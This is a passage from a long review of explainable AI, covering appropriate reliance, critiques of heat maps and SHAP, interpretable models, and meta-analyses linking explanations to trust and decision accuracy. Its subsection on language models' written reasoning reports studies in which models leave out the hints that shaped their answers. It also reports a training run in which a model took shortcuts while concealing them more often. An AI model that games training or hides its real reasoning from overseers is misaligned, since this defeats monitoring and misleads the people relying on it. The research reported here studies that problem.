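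Peters and Scharlau scored how well people could tell the two categories apart, with 0 meaning they were guessing. Advice raised the average score by 0.85 among those told to be sceptical and by 0.89 among the others. The sceptical group benefited slightly less from right advice. Wrong advice may also have harmed them slightly less, but that difference could be due to chance. The instruction came only at the start, so repeated warnings might work better. The result still supports the view's main point, because general wariness did not help people separate good advice from bad.

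The participants' trust fell and their distrust rose when the advice got much worse, though the paper's abstract mistakenly states the reverse. Neither attitude recovered when the advice improved, but the participants' scores did. By the end, their attitudes were therefore a poor guide to how well they were using the advice. Peters and Scharlau asked only one question about trust and one about distrust, and they say their results neither support nor contradict the two-attitude model.

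### Defining "appropriate" when the truth is unknown

To draw up the loan table, somebody has to know which 80 recommendations are right. The officer doesn't know this when she decides, and the bank may never find out, because it will learn whether its borrowers repay but not whether the people it refuses would have repaid.

Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau also object that someone who could always tell right advice from wrong would hardly need the AI. They add that this person would face no uncertainty, and trust matters only when the outcome is uncertain. Peters now says that the survey with Visser "oversimplifies" appropriate reliance by defining it as relying on the AI when it is correct and not when it is incorrect.

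Judging people by results can also be unfair. Suppose the officer knows that 80% of the model's recommendations are right but cannot tell which ones. Her best policy is to follow all of them. The usual definition would count following the 20% that are wrong as overreliance, although she could not have done better. A fairer standard would call her reliance appropriate if, given what she could reasonably know at the time, the advice was likely enough to be right for what was at stake. That standard does not require anyone to know the truth in advance, but it is much harder to apply in an experiment. It also varies with the setting. Peters suggests that people may need almost no distrust when they use AI for a creative task, and a great deal when it gives medical advice.

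Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau reply to the problem of unknown truth by treating perfect reliance as a theoretical aim. An explanation can bring people closer to it even if nobody reaches it. The bank could compare explanations A and B on old loans whose outcomes it knows, then use the better one for new applicants. This works as long as the new applicants are reasonably similar to the old ones.

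Another reply is that people can learn where a model tends to fail, without knowing whether it has failed this time. Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe this as forming a correct mental model of its "error boundaries". An officer who knows that the model does badly on business owners has good reason to look more closely at a baker's application. The bank can check what officers believe about the model's errors against its records, at least for the loans it approved. A global explanation or a table of error rates might teach officers where the model fails better than a separate chart for each applicant.

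Appropriate reliance might also include a sense of when to doubt. The officer may suspect that a refusal is wrong and ask for another payslip before deciding. Her suspicion can be useful without always being right, but it has to occur more often when the advice is wrong than when it is right, or her checks will waste time.

Such a feeling may be partly unconscious, so a questionnaire could miss it. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau therefore tried to detect it by measuring visual attention. They showed students pairs of abstract shapes with labels that supposedly came from an AI. Contrary to their expectation, wrongly labelled shapes did not attract more attention than correctly labelled ones. The students' overall capacity for attention fell when the labels were wrong, but the size of the drop was unrelated to how well they judged the labels.

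## The view that current explanations cannot justify trust in high-stakes use

Some researchers consider today's explanations a poor reason to trust an AI system when a mistake could kill a patient or keep someone in prison. They agree that people should rely on a system only as much as it deserves. But they doubt that a post-hoc explanation can show a doctor how much reliance that is, and they worry that she will treat it as evidence anyway.

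Critics of current explanations disagree about what a doctor should use instead. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, would base trust on thorough testing, even if the model remains a black box. A doctor could then use a sepsis alert that tests have shown to work, even if she cannot see how it produces its warnings. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would replace black boxes with interpretable models wherever possible, so the doctor would use an alert whose rules she can read.

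### How a convincing explanation can mislead

Suppose a neural network examines a chest X-ray and reports pneumonia. The software adds a heat map with a red patch over the lower right lung, where a radiologist can see a cloudy area. The map looks right, but it could mislead her like this:

1. During training, the network learned to respond to a faint texture that portable X-ray machines leave on images. Hospitals use these machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so the texture often accompanies pneumonia.
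2. On this X-ray, the texture happens to be strongest in the lower right lung.
3. The heat-map procedure estimates how much each part of the image affected the output, and colours that region red.
4. The radiologist sees the red patch over the cloudy area and concludes that the network recognised the cloudiness.

The map correctly shows where the network found its evidence, but not what the evidence was. The radiologist supplied that part herself. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) draws on Ghassemi and colleagues to describe this as confirmation bias, in which people assume that the model used the evidence they would have used. The example is invented, but Rudin describes a real network, studied by Zech and colleagues, that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images.

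The review *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* recommends comparing heat maps with experts' outlines of the diseased area. The comparison would catch a map that highlights the wrong area, but the map in the example would pass.

For a photograph of a dog in Rudin's example, the heat map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Developers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers never see that the map for the wrong label looks equally good.

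Those maps are incomplete, and others are unfaithful because they hardly depend on the model. Afroogh and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the internal settings of neural networks. Certain methods, particularly one called Guided Backprop, still produced similar-looking maps. The finding concerned only those methods, so Afroogh and colleagues go too far when they conclude that explanation algorithms in general give the same result whatever the model.

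Rudin also argues more generally that explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched a model's calculations completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. So a simple model that stands in for a complex one must differ from it somewhere, and if the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%. Even an explanation that always agreed with the model could misdescribe how it works, because two models can reach the same outputs using different factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS using race, among other factors, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal record are correlated with race and could produce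 the same pattern.

This argument is strongest against simple models that imitate complex ones. A statement about a model can be true without being complete, so the argument doesn't show that every explanation is false. If a bank tells an applicant that she would have qualified with €4,000 less debt, the bank can check this by running the model again. Rudin objects that such counterfactuals don't help someone who has information that the model doesn't use. For example, a judge who knows that a crime was unusually brutal can't work out from a counterfactual how much to add to the risk score.

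Even a perfectly faithful explanation can mislead people about the world. Suppose a laboratory machine's reading r is the patient's true level s of some substance plus the machine's error d that day, and the records also contain d. The best model subtracts the error:

score = r − d = (s + d) − d = s

A SHAP chart would correctly give d a large contribution, because the model uses it. But the machine's error has nothing to do with whether the patient is ill, so a doctor who took d for a risk factor would be mistaken. Statisticians call d a suppressor variable, and Afroogh and colleagues consider such variables a serious problem for feature attribution.

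### Trust based on validation

Ghassemi and colleagues argue that explanation methods can fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients. Until better methods exist, they recommend rigorous validation as "a more direct means" of achieving what people want from explanations, and they caution against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable. Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same source as its training data. External validation tests it on patients from elsewhere. The external test is harder to pass and more informative for a hospital considering buying the model.

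Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, object to such a requirement because many of the AI devices that US regulators have cleared are black boxes, so requiring explanations would in practice mean requiring post-hoc ones. They say these explanations give people "ersatz understanding", according to the trade publication Health Exec, in *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

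Supporters of validation often compare AI with drugs. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, because trials showed that it is effective. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that demanding more of AI would be a double standard. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) reports several replies. One is that evidence for AI is more likely to be confounded, meaning that something other than the disease explains the good results. For example, a network that recognises portable X-ray machines instead of signs of disease would do well in every hospital that uses those machines the way the first hospital did.

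The comparison is also weaker because a paracetamol tablet is the same in every hospital, whereas a model's inputs change with the equipment and the patients. Rudin notes that new X-ray equipment can substantially reduce a model's accuracy. This is a reason to validate models repeatedly and at many sites, which makes the proposal more expensive but doesn't refute it.

### Interpretable models instead of black boxes

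Rudin rejects the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age or blood pressure, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Rudin's main example is a model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. The whole model is:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
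- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

The constant λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County in Florida, the list's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person.

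Short models also reduce the chance of clerical mistakes. Rudin supposes that staff enter each item wrongly 1% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake across 130 items is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. With the three items that the CORELS list uses, the chance is about 3%.

Interpretability can improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, where different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. Interpretable models helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting these improved predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

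The case is weaker for images and text, where deep learning has large advantages and it is harder to say what an interpretable model would be. Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, and reports never having encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. This is one researcher's experience, mostly with tabular data. Interpretable models also take more expertise and computation to build, and companies have less reason to build them because it is hard to charge for a very short rule.

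Rudin and several colleagues later set out principles for the field. One of them, as summarised in *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022), is that interpretable models do not necessarily create trust and may create distrust, but allow users "to decide whether to trust them". This is close to the idea of appropriate reliance. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), they also complain that review papers have "universally failed" to distinguish explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model. "Universally" is too strong today, since Haag's meta-analysis separates the two. But the distinction still matters when reading reviews, because an average over SHAP charts and readable rules may not describe either of them accurately.

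People who can read a model may still not use it well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. In their first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, the formula used either two features of the apartment or all eight. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone.

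People who saw the two-feature formula were best at anticipating its predictions, but they did not follow them any more closely, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. People who saw either formula were worse at correcting its large overestimates for odd apartments, such as those with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The formula may have given them too much to look at, because this difference almost disappeared in a later experiment when a note pointed out what was odd. The participants were laypeople with little at stake, so a judge or an engineer might do better. Still, the results show that people may not use the opportunity that Rudin's principle describes.

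### The case for moving beyond explainable AI

Afroogh and colleagues make the broadest version of this criticism in a February 2026 position paper on post-hoc explanations of deep neural networks and language models. The paper has 49 authors, including Ghassemi. They argue that the field cannot achieve its main aim of helping users trust AI appropriately, and that reforming it may make matters worse.

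Part of their argument is conceptual. They argue that an explanation detailed enough to be faithful to a deep network is too complicated for most users, so any explanation simple enough for them is unfaithful or incomplete. They also describe a regress that starts when the explanation comes from a second model that doesn't fully match the first. Someone then needs a third model to explain how the two are related, then a fourth, and so on. If the second model does match, the first was never a black box and the explanation is unnecessary.

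The regress is not convincing, because an analyst can check an explanation against the model with a deletion test, which doesn't require a third model. The other branch follows largely from how Afroogh and colleagues define their terms, since their glossary describes the second model in explainable AI as either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. The remaining problem is a trade-off between detail and simplicity, and its severity depends on the model and on what the user wants to know.

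Their empirical claims are uneven too. They report that in a study of 457 clinicians, a biased AI with explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The figure is correct, but *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), which describes the original trial, reports that the same biased AI without explanations reduced accuracy by 11.3 points. The bias caused the drop in accuracy and the explanations did not correct it. The small difference in their favour could be due to chance.

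Afroogh and colleagues also cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues as evidence that explanations can make people worse at detecting an AI's errors. But participants in that experiment saw a transparent formula, not a post-hoc explanation. Any doubt it raises is therefore about interpretable models, which Afroogh and colleagues exclude from their criticism and prefer when those models perform well enough.

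The most serious problem is a claim about sepsis that its cited source does not support. Afroogh and colleagues write that explanations of sepsis models led physicians to over-rely on the models, and that the models turned out to be detecting hospital routines instead of disease. They cite *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI* (Coupland and colleagues, 2025), which describes a computer simulation with no sepsis model and no physicians. Coupland and colleagues simulated the childhoods of 100,000 people and made up rules for who would become ill, so they could compare SHAP values with the true causes.

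Coupland and colleagues' findings do support a different part of the argument. SHAP's explanations matched the simplest rules, but often not the complicated ones. Under one rule, people became ill if one kind of misfortune came before another and a third kind never happened. A neural network called InceptionTime predicted the outcome almost perfectly, but in the case they examined, SHAP counted every instance of the first misfortune as evidence against illness. A public health official who used that explanation to decide what to prevent could have chosen badly.

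In another of the paper's examples, a language model read requests for brain scans and chose how each scan should be done, and heat maps marked the words that had influenced its choice. Deleting those words made the model perform much worse, so it did rely on them, but experts found that the maps often missed the medically decisive words. Afroogh and colleagues at one point treat these omissions as proof that the maps misrepresented the model. Elsewhere they admit that the model itself may have been using the wrong words, in which case the maps had correctly shown a fault in the model.

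They propose instead that experts test and certify AI systems, and that other people rely on the certified results as patients rely on a pharmacist. Developers would keep the current tools, but users would no longer be shown their output as explanations. They acknowledge that certification could be slow, that experts have biases, and that powerful interests could capture the process. They also leave open how a doctor should recognise the occasional wrong answer from a certified system.

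### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. This can look like a much better explanation than a heat map. Unlike a SHAP chart, the text comes from the model itself and may help it reach the answer. But the text can omit what decided the answer. For example, a chatbot might recommend antibiotics and cite the patient's lactate when its recommendation depended on a colleague's guess in the notes.

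Researchers can test for such omissions by asking questions with and without a hint, finding the cases where the hint changed the answer, and counting how often it appears in the written reasoning. If hints change 40 answers and appear in the reasoning for 10 of them, the rate is 25%.

In an early version of this test in 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and they justified it with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

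The problem is not confined to those older models, and training can make it worse. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, Google described a training run in which it had accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but that did not mean it took fewer. The share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone could have mistaken the change for better behaviour. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

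These rates show that a reader can't assume fluent reasoning is complete. They come from planted hints and from shortcuts in training, so they don't measure how often a medical chatbot omits its real reasons. An explanation can also be faithful but wrong, if the model used a wrong reason. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study in which 25% of GPT-4's explanations gave wrong reasons for correct judgements about the reliability of news. That is worrying, especially as people tend to rely more on an answer that comes with an explanation, but it doesn't show that those explanations were unfaithful.

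### Reasons to keep explanations

Explanations can be useful even if they are a poor basis for trust, most clearly for finding faults. Rudin says an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the problem with the network that responded to the word "portable". A developer can look at hundreds of heat maps, notice a suspicious pattern and investigate it. She doesn't need every map to be right, because a misleading one only wastes some of her time.

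A doctor deciding about one patient can't check a pattern across hundreds of cases, but validation can't fully tell her whether to trust the model for that patient either. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients and it is right about 950. It is right about 882 of the 900 who have never had lung surgery (98%) but only 68 of the 100 who have (68%). The overall figure of 95% would badly mislead a doctor whose patient has had lung surgery. The hospital can publish separate figures, but only for groups that someone thought to check and that contain enough patients.

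An explanation could in principle help her by showing that the model had reacted to a surgical scar, but the trial by Jabbour and colleagues suggests that this may not work in practice. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, yet clinicians' accuracy did not recover. Current explanations may therefore not make up for the limits of validation.

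People affected by a decision may also want an explanation so that they can challenge it. Freyer and colleagues report that the philosophers Ploug and Holm take the right to challenge a decision seriously, but think it requires information about the data the system used, its possible biases, its performance and its part in the decision, rather than an explanation. A patient could use this information to argue that the system performs badly for people like her, without knowing how it calculated her score.

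Freyer and colleagues collected 44 papers on whether medical AI must be explainable to be ethically acceptable. Seventeen argued that it must, including three that would accept only interpretable models, and 27 rejected a general requirement. According to roughly a third, the level of explanation needed depends on the context, such as the risks and benefits or the patient's values. These counts don't establish which side is right. Freyer and colleagues excluded empirical studies, so the papers mostly argue about what explanations could do.

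Much of the disagreement is about responsibility. Some of the 17 papers argue that giving reasons is part of being accountable, and that neither the developer nor the doctor can fairly be blamed for harm caused by a system nobody understands. Kempt and Nagel reply that a doctor who disagrees with an AI can ask another doctor for a second opinion. That would work for a planned operation, but a doctor treating a septic patient at night may have nobody to ask.

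The law may require an explanation regardless of the philosophical debate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that the EU's data protection regulation requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Rudin points out that it is unclear whether an explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful to comply. The EU's AI Act came into force in 2024, and its duties are being phased in over several years. For high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, it requires that the people in charge can interpret the output correctly and understand what the system can and cannot do. Freyer and colleagues conclude that medical systems must therefore use interpretable models or post-hoc explanations. However, the passages they quote refer to the interpretation tools "available" without prescribing any.

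A company might meet such duties with a chart that is easy to read but wrong about the model. Rudin would prefer a law that bans black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder alternative would require companies to report an interpretable model's accuracy on the same task. A hospital could then see how much accuracy, if any, it would give up by choosing a model that its doctors can read.

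## How strong the link between explanation and trust is

On average, people who see explanations report slightly more trust in an AI system than people who don't. Atf and Lewis put the correlation between explainability and trust at 0.196. A single small experiment could easily miss an effect of that size. The effect also varies so much between settings that the average is of little use for predicting the effect in any one hospital.

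### The pooled correlation

Atf and Lewis pooled their 90 studies, published from 2017 to 2024, with a random-effects model, which assumes that the true correlation differs between studies and estimates the average. The 95% confidence interval for that average was 0.174 to 0.218, so the link is unlikely to be due to chance.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. Here 0.196² is 0.038, so only about 4% of the variation in trust goes with variation in explainability. In an experiment with two equal groups, one of which sees explanations, the same correlation corresponds to a standardised difference of

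d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.392 / 0.981 ≈ 0.40

About 61% of the time, a randomly chosen person who had seen explanations would report more trust than a randomly chosen person who had not. If explanations made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

Atf and Lewis report heterogeneity of 78%, so most of the variation between their studies reflects real differences. They put the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, which is a standard deviation of about 0.095. These figures allow a rough calculation, not one from the paper itself, of where the true correlation in a new study would probably fall:

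0.196 ± 1.96 × 0.095 ≈ 0.01 to 0.38

Correlations can't exceed 1, and the usual adjustment for this limit lowers the top of the range to 0.37. Expressed as standardised differences, the two ends of the range are about 0.02 and 0.8. A hospital that adds explanations to its alert might therefore see almost no change in its doctors' trust or a large increase, and it can't predict which from the average.

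If the true correlations follow a bell curve, these figures also imply that explanations lower trust in only about one setting in 50. That seems too few, given experiments such as the one by Leichtmann and colleagues, in which explanations lowered trust in a mushroom-identification system.

### Problems in the meta-analysis

Atf and Lewis call the correlation between explanation and trust "moderate" in their abstract but "weak" in the text. By a common convention, a correlation of 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium, so "weak" is the better description.

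A more serious problem is that Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative studies, yet they describe 30 of their 90 studies as qualitative. An interview study may report that doctors wanted reasons for an alert, but it doesn't normally produce a correlation. Either many of the 30 are mislabeled, or their results entered the average in a way the paper doesn't make clear.

A rough check suggests that the average does rest on about 90 results. If k studies of similar size each contribute one result, the confidence interval should extend on either side of the average by about

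1.96 × √(0.009 / (0.78 × k))

This gives 0.022 with 90 studies, which matches the reported interval, and 0.027 with 60. The 30 studies therefore probably contributed results, unless some of the other 60 contributed several each.

Atf and Lewis also report two different intervals and two different Z-values (the estimate divided by its standard error) for the random-effects result. A single analysis would produce only one of each. The interval from 0.174 to 0.218 is consistent with their other figures.

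They judged publication bias from a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its precision. Results from small studies scatter more widely around the average than those from large ones, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. If researchers have left small studies with disappointing results unpublished, one lower corner will look empty. But people can read the same plot differently, and a funnel can be lopsided for other reasons, such as small studies testing more elaborate explanations. With heterogeneity of 78%, the plot can't establish whether there is publication bias.

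Because of these problems, the third decimal place is meaningless and the true uncertainty is wider than the interval, but they don't rule out a link.

### How counting studies creates disagreement

Rong and colleagues found that about half of the relevant studies confirmed an increase in trust and half did not. The studies may disagree, but vote counting could also produce this split if the effect were weak and the same in every study.

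Suppose ten teams run the same experiment, each with 50 people who see explanations and 50 who don't, and explanations always raise trust by 0.4 standard deviations. The standard error, which indicates how far a result typically strays from the truth by chance, is about

√(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2

A difference has to be about twice the standard error, or 0.4, to be statistically significant. The true difference is also 0.4, so about half of the teams will get a significant result. A reviewer would typically count five studies in favour and five against, but the number in favour would vary by chance, falling between three and seven about 89% of the time.

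The expected count depends heavily on the size of the experiments:

| People per group | Chance of a significant increase | Expected number out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 28% | 3 |
| 50 | 51% | 5 |
| 100 | 80% | 8 |
| 200 | 98% | 10 |

Two reviewers could count correctly and still disagree because one of them had found larger studies.

Counting significant results can also exaggerate disagreement within a single experiment. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, greater transparency raised trust by 0.34 standard deviations when the automation gave no information about its own confidence, but made no significant difference when it did. A count would record one success and one failure. However, the effect of transparency did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.20), so both results may reflect the same underlying effect.

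Small experiments also make publication bias more damaging. If only the five teams with significant results published, the average published difference would be about 0.56 instead of 0.4. A meta-analyst who pooled those five results correctly would still overestimate the effect by 40%.

If the true difference were 0.4 everywhere, a team with 50 people per group would find a significant decrease in trust only about once in 30,000 experiments. Yet Visser and colleagues list three negative effects among 41 questionnaire results. Some of the experimenters they cite changed more than the explanation, which might account for a few of these effects. Even so, explanations probably lower trust in some settings, since small samples could explain many of the studies that found no effect but not the ones that found a clear decrease.

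### Correlation and cause

A pooled correlation can't show that explanations cause trust unless the studies behind it can. Surveys are the weakest evidence. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, asked 342 AI users in South Korea to rate one system that they had chosen themselves. People who thought the system explained itself well also tended to feel that they understood it, and people who felt that they understood it tended to trust it:

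0.349 × 0.388 ≈ 0.135

Someone who rated explainability one standard deviation higher would be expected to report about 0.14 standard deviations more trust by way of understanding. Perceived accuracy was more strongly linked to trust (0.492) than understanding was (0.388).

Explanations may have produced that trust, but someone who already trusts a chatbot may rate its explanations generously, and a system that is usually right may get good ratings for everything. Rehman acknowledges that the results describe associations between people's perceptions and don't establish causal effects.

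Yu's doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (2025), includes a meta-analysis of 104 articles published by April 2023. Yu looked at transparency, meaning how apparent a system's rules and inner logic are to the user, which is somewhat broader than explanation. The average correlation between transparency and trust was 0.26 across 66 studies, after a correction for unreliable questionnaires. It was 0.47 in the five correlational studies and 0.25 in the 61 experiments.

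We would expect this pattern if surveys exaggerate the effect, but with only five correlational studies, the gap could be due to chance. Yu found a wider gap for people's experience with AI, which correlated with trust at 0.47 in correlational studies and 0.09 in experiments. Experimenters can't easily assign people years of experience, so random assignment probably doesn't explain that gap. Who took part, or which systems they rated, may matter as much.

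The 61 experiments come closest to a causal estimate, and a correlation of 0.25 corresponds to a standardised difference of about 0.5. But an experiment isolates the effect of an explanation only if nothing else changes with it. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants made loan decisions with good and bad AI systems. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations, 3.51 with basic ones, 3.87 with contextual ones and 4.22 with interactive ones. Trust was about 1.8 standard deviations higher with interactive explanations than with none, which is more than twice the top of the range calculated from Atf and Lewis's figures. Interactive explanations also give people more to do and more control over what they see, so the increase may not come from the explanations' content alone.

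In the egg-cooking experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, practice may also explain part of the increase in trust. Trust rose by about 0.4 standard deviations among participants who received explanations as rules, close to Atf and Lewis's average. These participants' familiarity ratings rose from 2.0 to 2.4 out of 5, while their ratings of understanding and predictability stayed at 3.2.

An experiment's design also affects how large its result looks. Gao and colleagues report that the version of their code-review system accounted for about 20% of the variation in trust, measured by partial eta squared. This figure isn't comparable to Atf and Lewis's 4%, because each participant used all three versions, so the analysis could remove differences in how trusting people generally are before calculating the share. A meta-analyst who converted the 20% directly into a correlation would get 0.45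 and badly overstate the effect.

Yu's results also vary more than Atf and Lewis's. The true correlations for transparency averaged 0.26, with a standard deviation of about 0.20. If they follow a bell curve, transparency lowers trust in about one setting in ten. That rate fits the scattered negative findings better than one in 50 does.

Yu's checks for publication bias aren't conclusive either. Yu reports that it would take more than 1.3 million unpublished studies that found no effect to make the overall result non-significant. But that figure is based on 592 pooled results on subjects as different as transparency, age and personality, so it is weak evidence about explanations. Yu did test each relationship separately in an appendix, but chose not to look for unpublished studies.

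Both meta-analyses report a positive average effect, but they cover overlapping years and may share many studies, so one doesn't independently confirm the other. Explanations seem to raise reported trust by between a quarter and half of a standard deviation on average, though the true effect could be smaller because of publication bias.

### Other influences on trust

In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2023) pooled data from 65 articles and found that characteristics of the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust. These included the AI's reliability and how human it seemed and, as Visser and colleagues note, the user's expertise and personality.

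In the presentation *Trust in AI*, co-author Hancock (2021) says reliability is "critical" but rigorous research on trust in AI is "threadbare". The team excluded vulnerable groups, such as medical populations and people under 18, so its results may not apply to patients.

Yu's newer meta-analysis allows a comparison of sizes:

| Influence | Average correlation with trust | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
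| Attitude towards technology in general | 0.65 | 8 |
| Social influence (important people think one should use the AI) | 0.57 | 9 |
| Quality of the AI's information | 0.37 | 23 |
| Human-like qualities | 0.32 | 27 |
| Transparency | 0.26 | 66 |
| Performance | 0.24 | 68 |
| Experience with AI | 0.20 | 24 |
| Experience with the task | 0.08 | 10 |
| Age | −0.01 | 22 |

Some of the strongest links in this table are between attitudes that are hard to tell apart, so the table is not a ranking of what a hospital should work on. Someone who likes technology will probably say they trust a particular piece of it, so asking about both in one questionnaire is almost asking the same question twice. Trust correlated even more strongly with the AI's perceived ability, at 0.70.

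The most surprising result is that performance seems to matter no more than transparency. In experiments alone, its correlation with trust was 0.15, compared with 0.25 for transparency. But the size of an effect depends on how much the experimenter varies the factor being tested. Comparing a 90% accurate model with an 85% accurate one will show little difference in trust, while a gap as wide as the one between Scharowski and colleagues' good and bad chatbots can have a very large effect. Yu's performance category also includes qualities other than accuracy, such as ease of use and consistency.

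Performance correlated more strongly with trust in offline studies (0.40) than in online ones (0.21), though the offline figure comes from only 638 people. If the difference is real, online experiments may understate how much doctors' trust in an alert depends on whether it works.

*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* reports that people with more knowledge of the subject and the technology generally trust AI more, but that trust can rise and then fall as people gain experience. A correlation measures only how closely two things follow a straight line, so it could be near zero even if experience strongly affected trust. This may be one reason why the correlation between task experience and trust is only 0.08.

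Reviewers have less evidence on how trust depends on who built the system. A doctor might trust an alert from her own hospital more than one from an unfamiliar company, regardless of what either explains. Yu had too few studies to calculate an average for this effect, or for the effects of leadership and regulation. Chakraborty and colleagues did ask about the developers' intentions in their trust questionnaire. Among participants who received rules, the average rating stayed at 3.3 out of 5, so explaining the system did little to change their opinion of its developers.

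An even larger meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents*, covers 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people, but it measures acceptance of AI rather than trust.

A factor can strongly influence trust without being beneficial. Kaplan and colleagues found that some influences on trust are unrelated to how well the AI performs, and Hancock warns that designers could use the findings to increase trust "even in Malevolent Systems".

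### Evidence that would settle the size

More studies of the usual kind would narrow the confidence interval without making the average much more useful. Researchers would learn more from experiments in which everyone gets the same advice from the same system, but only some people, chosen at random, see an explanation. If each person uses the system both with and without explanations, the order should vary so that the effect of practice isn't mistaken for an effect of the explanations.

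These experiments would have to be large. To estimate a standardised difference to within 0.1 in either direction, a team needs about 770 people per group:

1.96 × √(2/770) ≈ 0.1

Studies of the general public can recruit 1,540 people. Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues recruited 1,921 from 20 countries for *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*. Few teams could recruit that many intensive-care doctors, so experiments on specialists will probably have to combine results from many hospitals. Running the same experiment in each hospital would also show how much the effect really varies, which is hard to learn from studies that use different systems, explanations and questionnaires.

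Researchers would also have to agree on what they are measuring. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025. Twelve did not define trust, and the other 21 took their definitions from nine sources. Twenty-four of the 33 measured trust only through participants' self-reports.

Relying on self-reports matters because reported trust is only loosely connected with behaviour. Yu found an average correlation of 0.26 between trust as an attitude and trust as behaviour. If explanations affected behaviour only by changing people's attitudes, and both average correlations reflected cause and effect, the correlation between explanation and behaviour would be about

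0.196 × 0.26 ≈ 0.05

An effect that small would be almost impossible to detect in a typical experiment. Explanations may also affect behaviour directly, for example by helping a doctor notice a mistake, so researchers need to record what people do as well as what they say.

Finally, each experiment should include both a good system and a bad one. If an explanation raises trust in an accurate sepsis alert by 0.4 standard deviations and lowers trust in an inaccurate one by the same amount, the average effect is zero. A meta-analyst would record that explanations made no difference, even though they helped doctors tell the two systems apart. Analysts could avoid this by pooling the results for good and bad systems separately, if researchers published all their results, including the disappointing ones.

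## Whether explanations improve decisions

A hospital buys a sepsis alert so that more septic patients get antibiotics in time and fewer other patients get them needlessly. Explanations that make doctors trust the alert more without changing their decisions don't help anyone, and they do harm if the extra trust leads doctors to act on more false alerts. Many experiments have compared people's decisions with and without explanations. On average, explanations improve accuracy by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, while they seem to raise reported trust by a quarter to half of a standard deviation.

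### The pooled experiments

Haag pooled 33 studies, from 27 articles, that measured the share of decisions each person got right. In each study, one group saw an AI's advice with explanations, and another saw the advice alone or had no help.

| Comparison | Average difference (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Participants | Heterogeneity (I²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 4,589 | 86% |
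| Advice with explanations, against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 7,706 | 50% |

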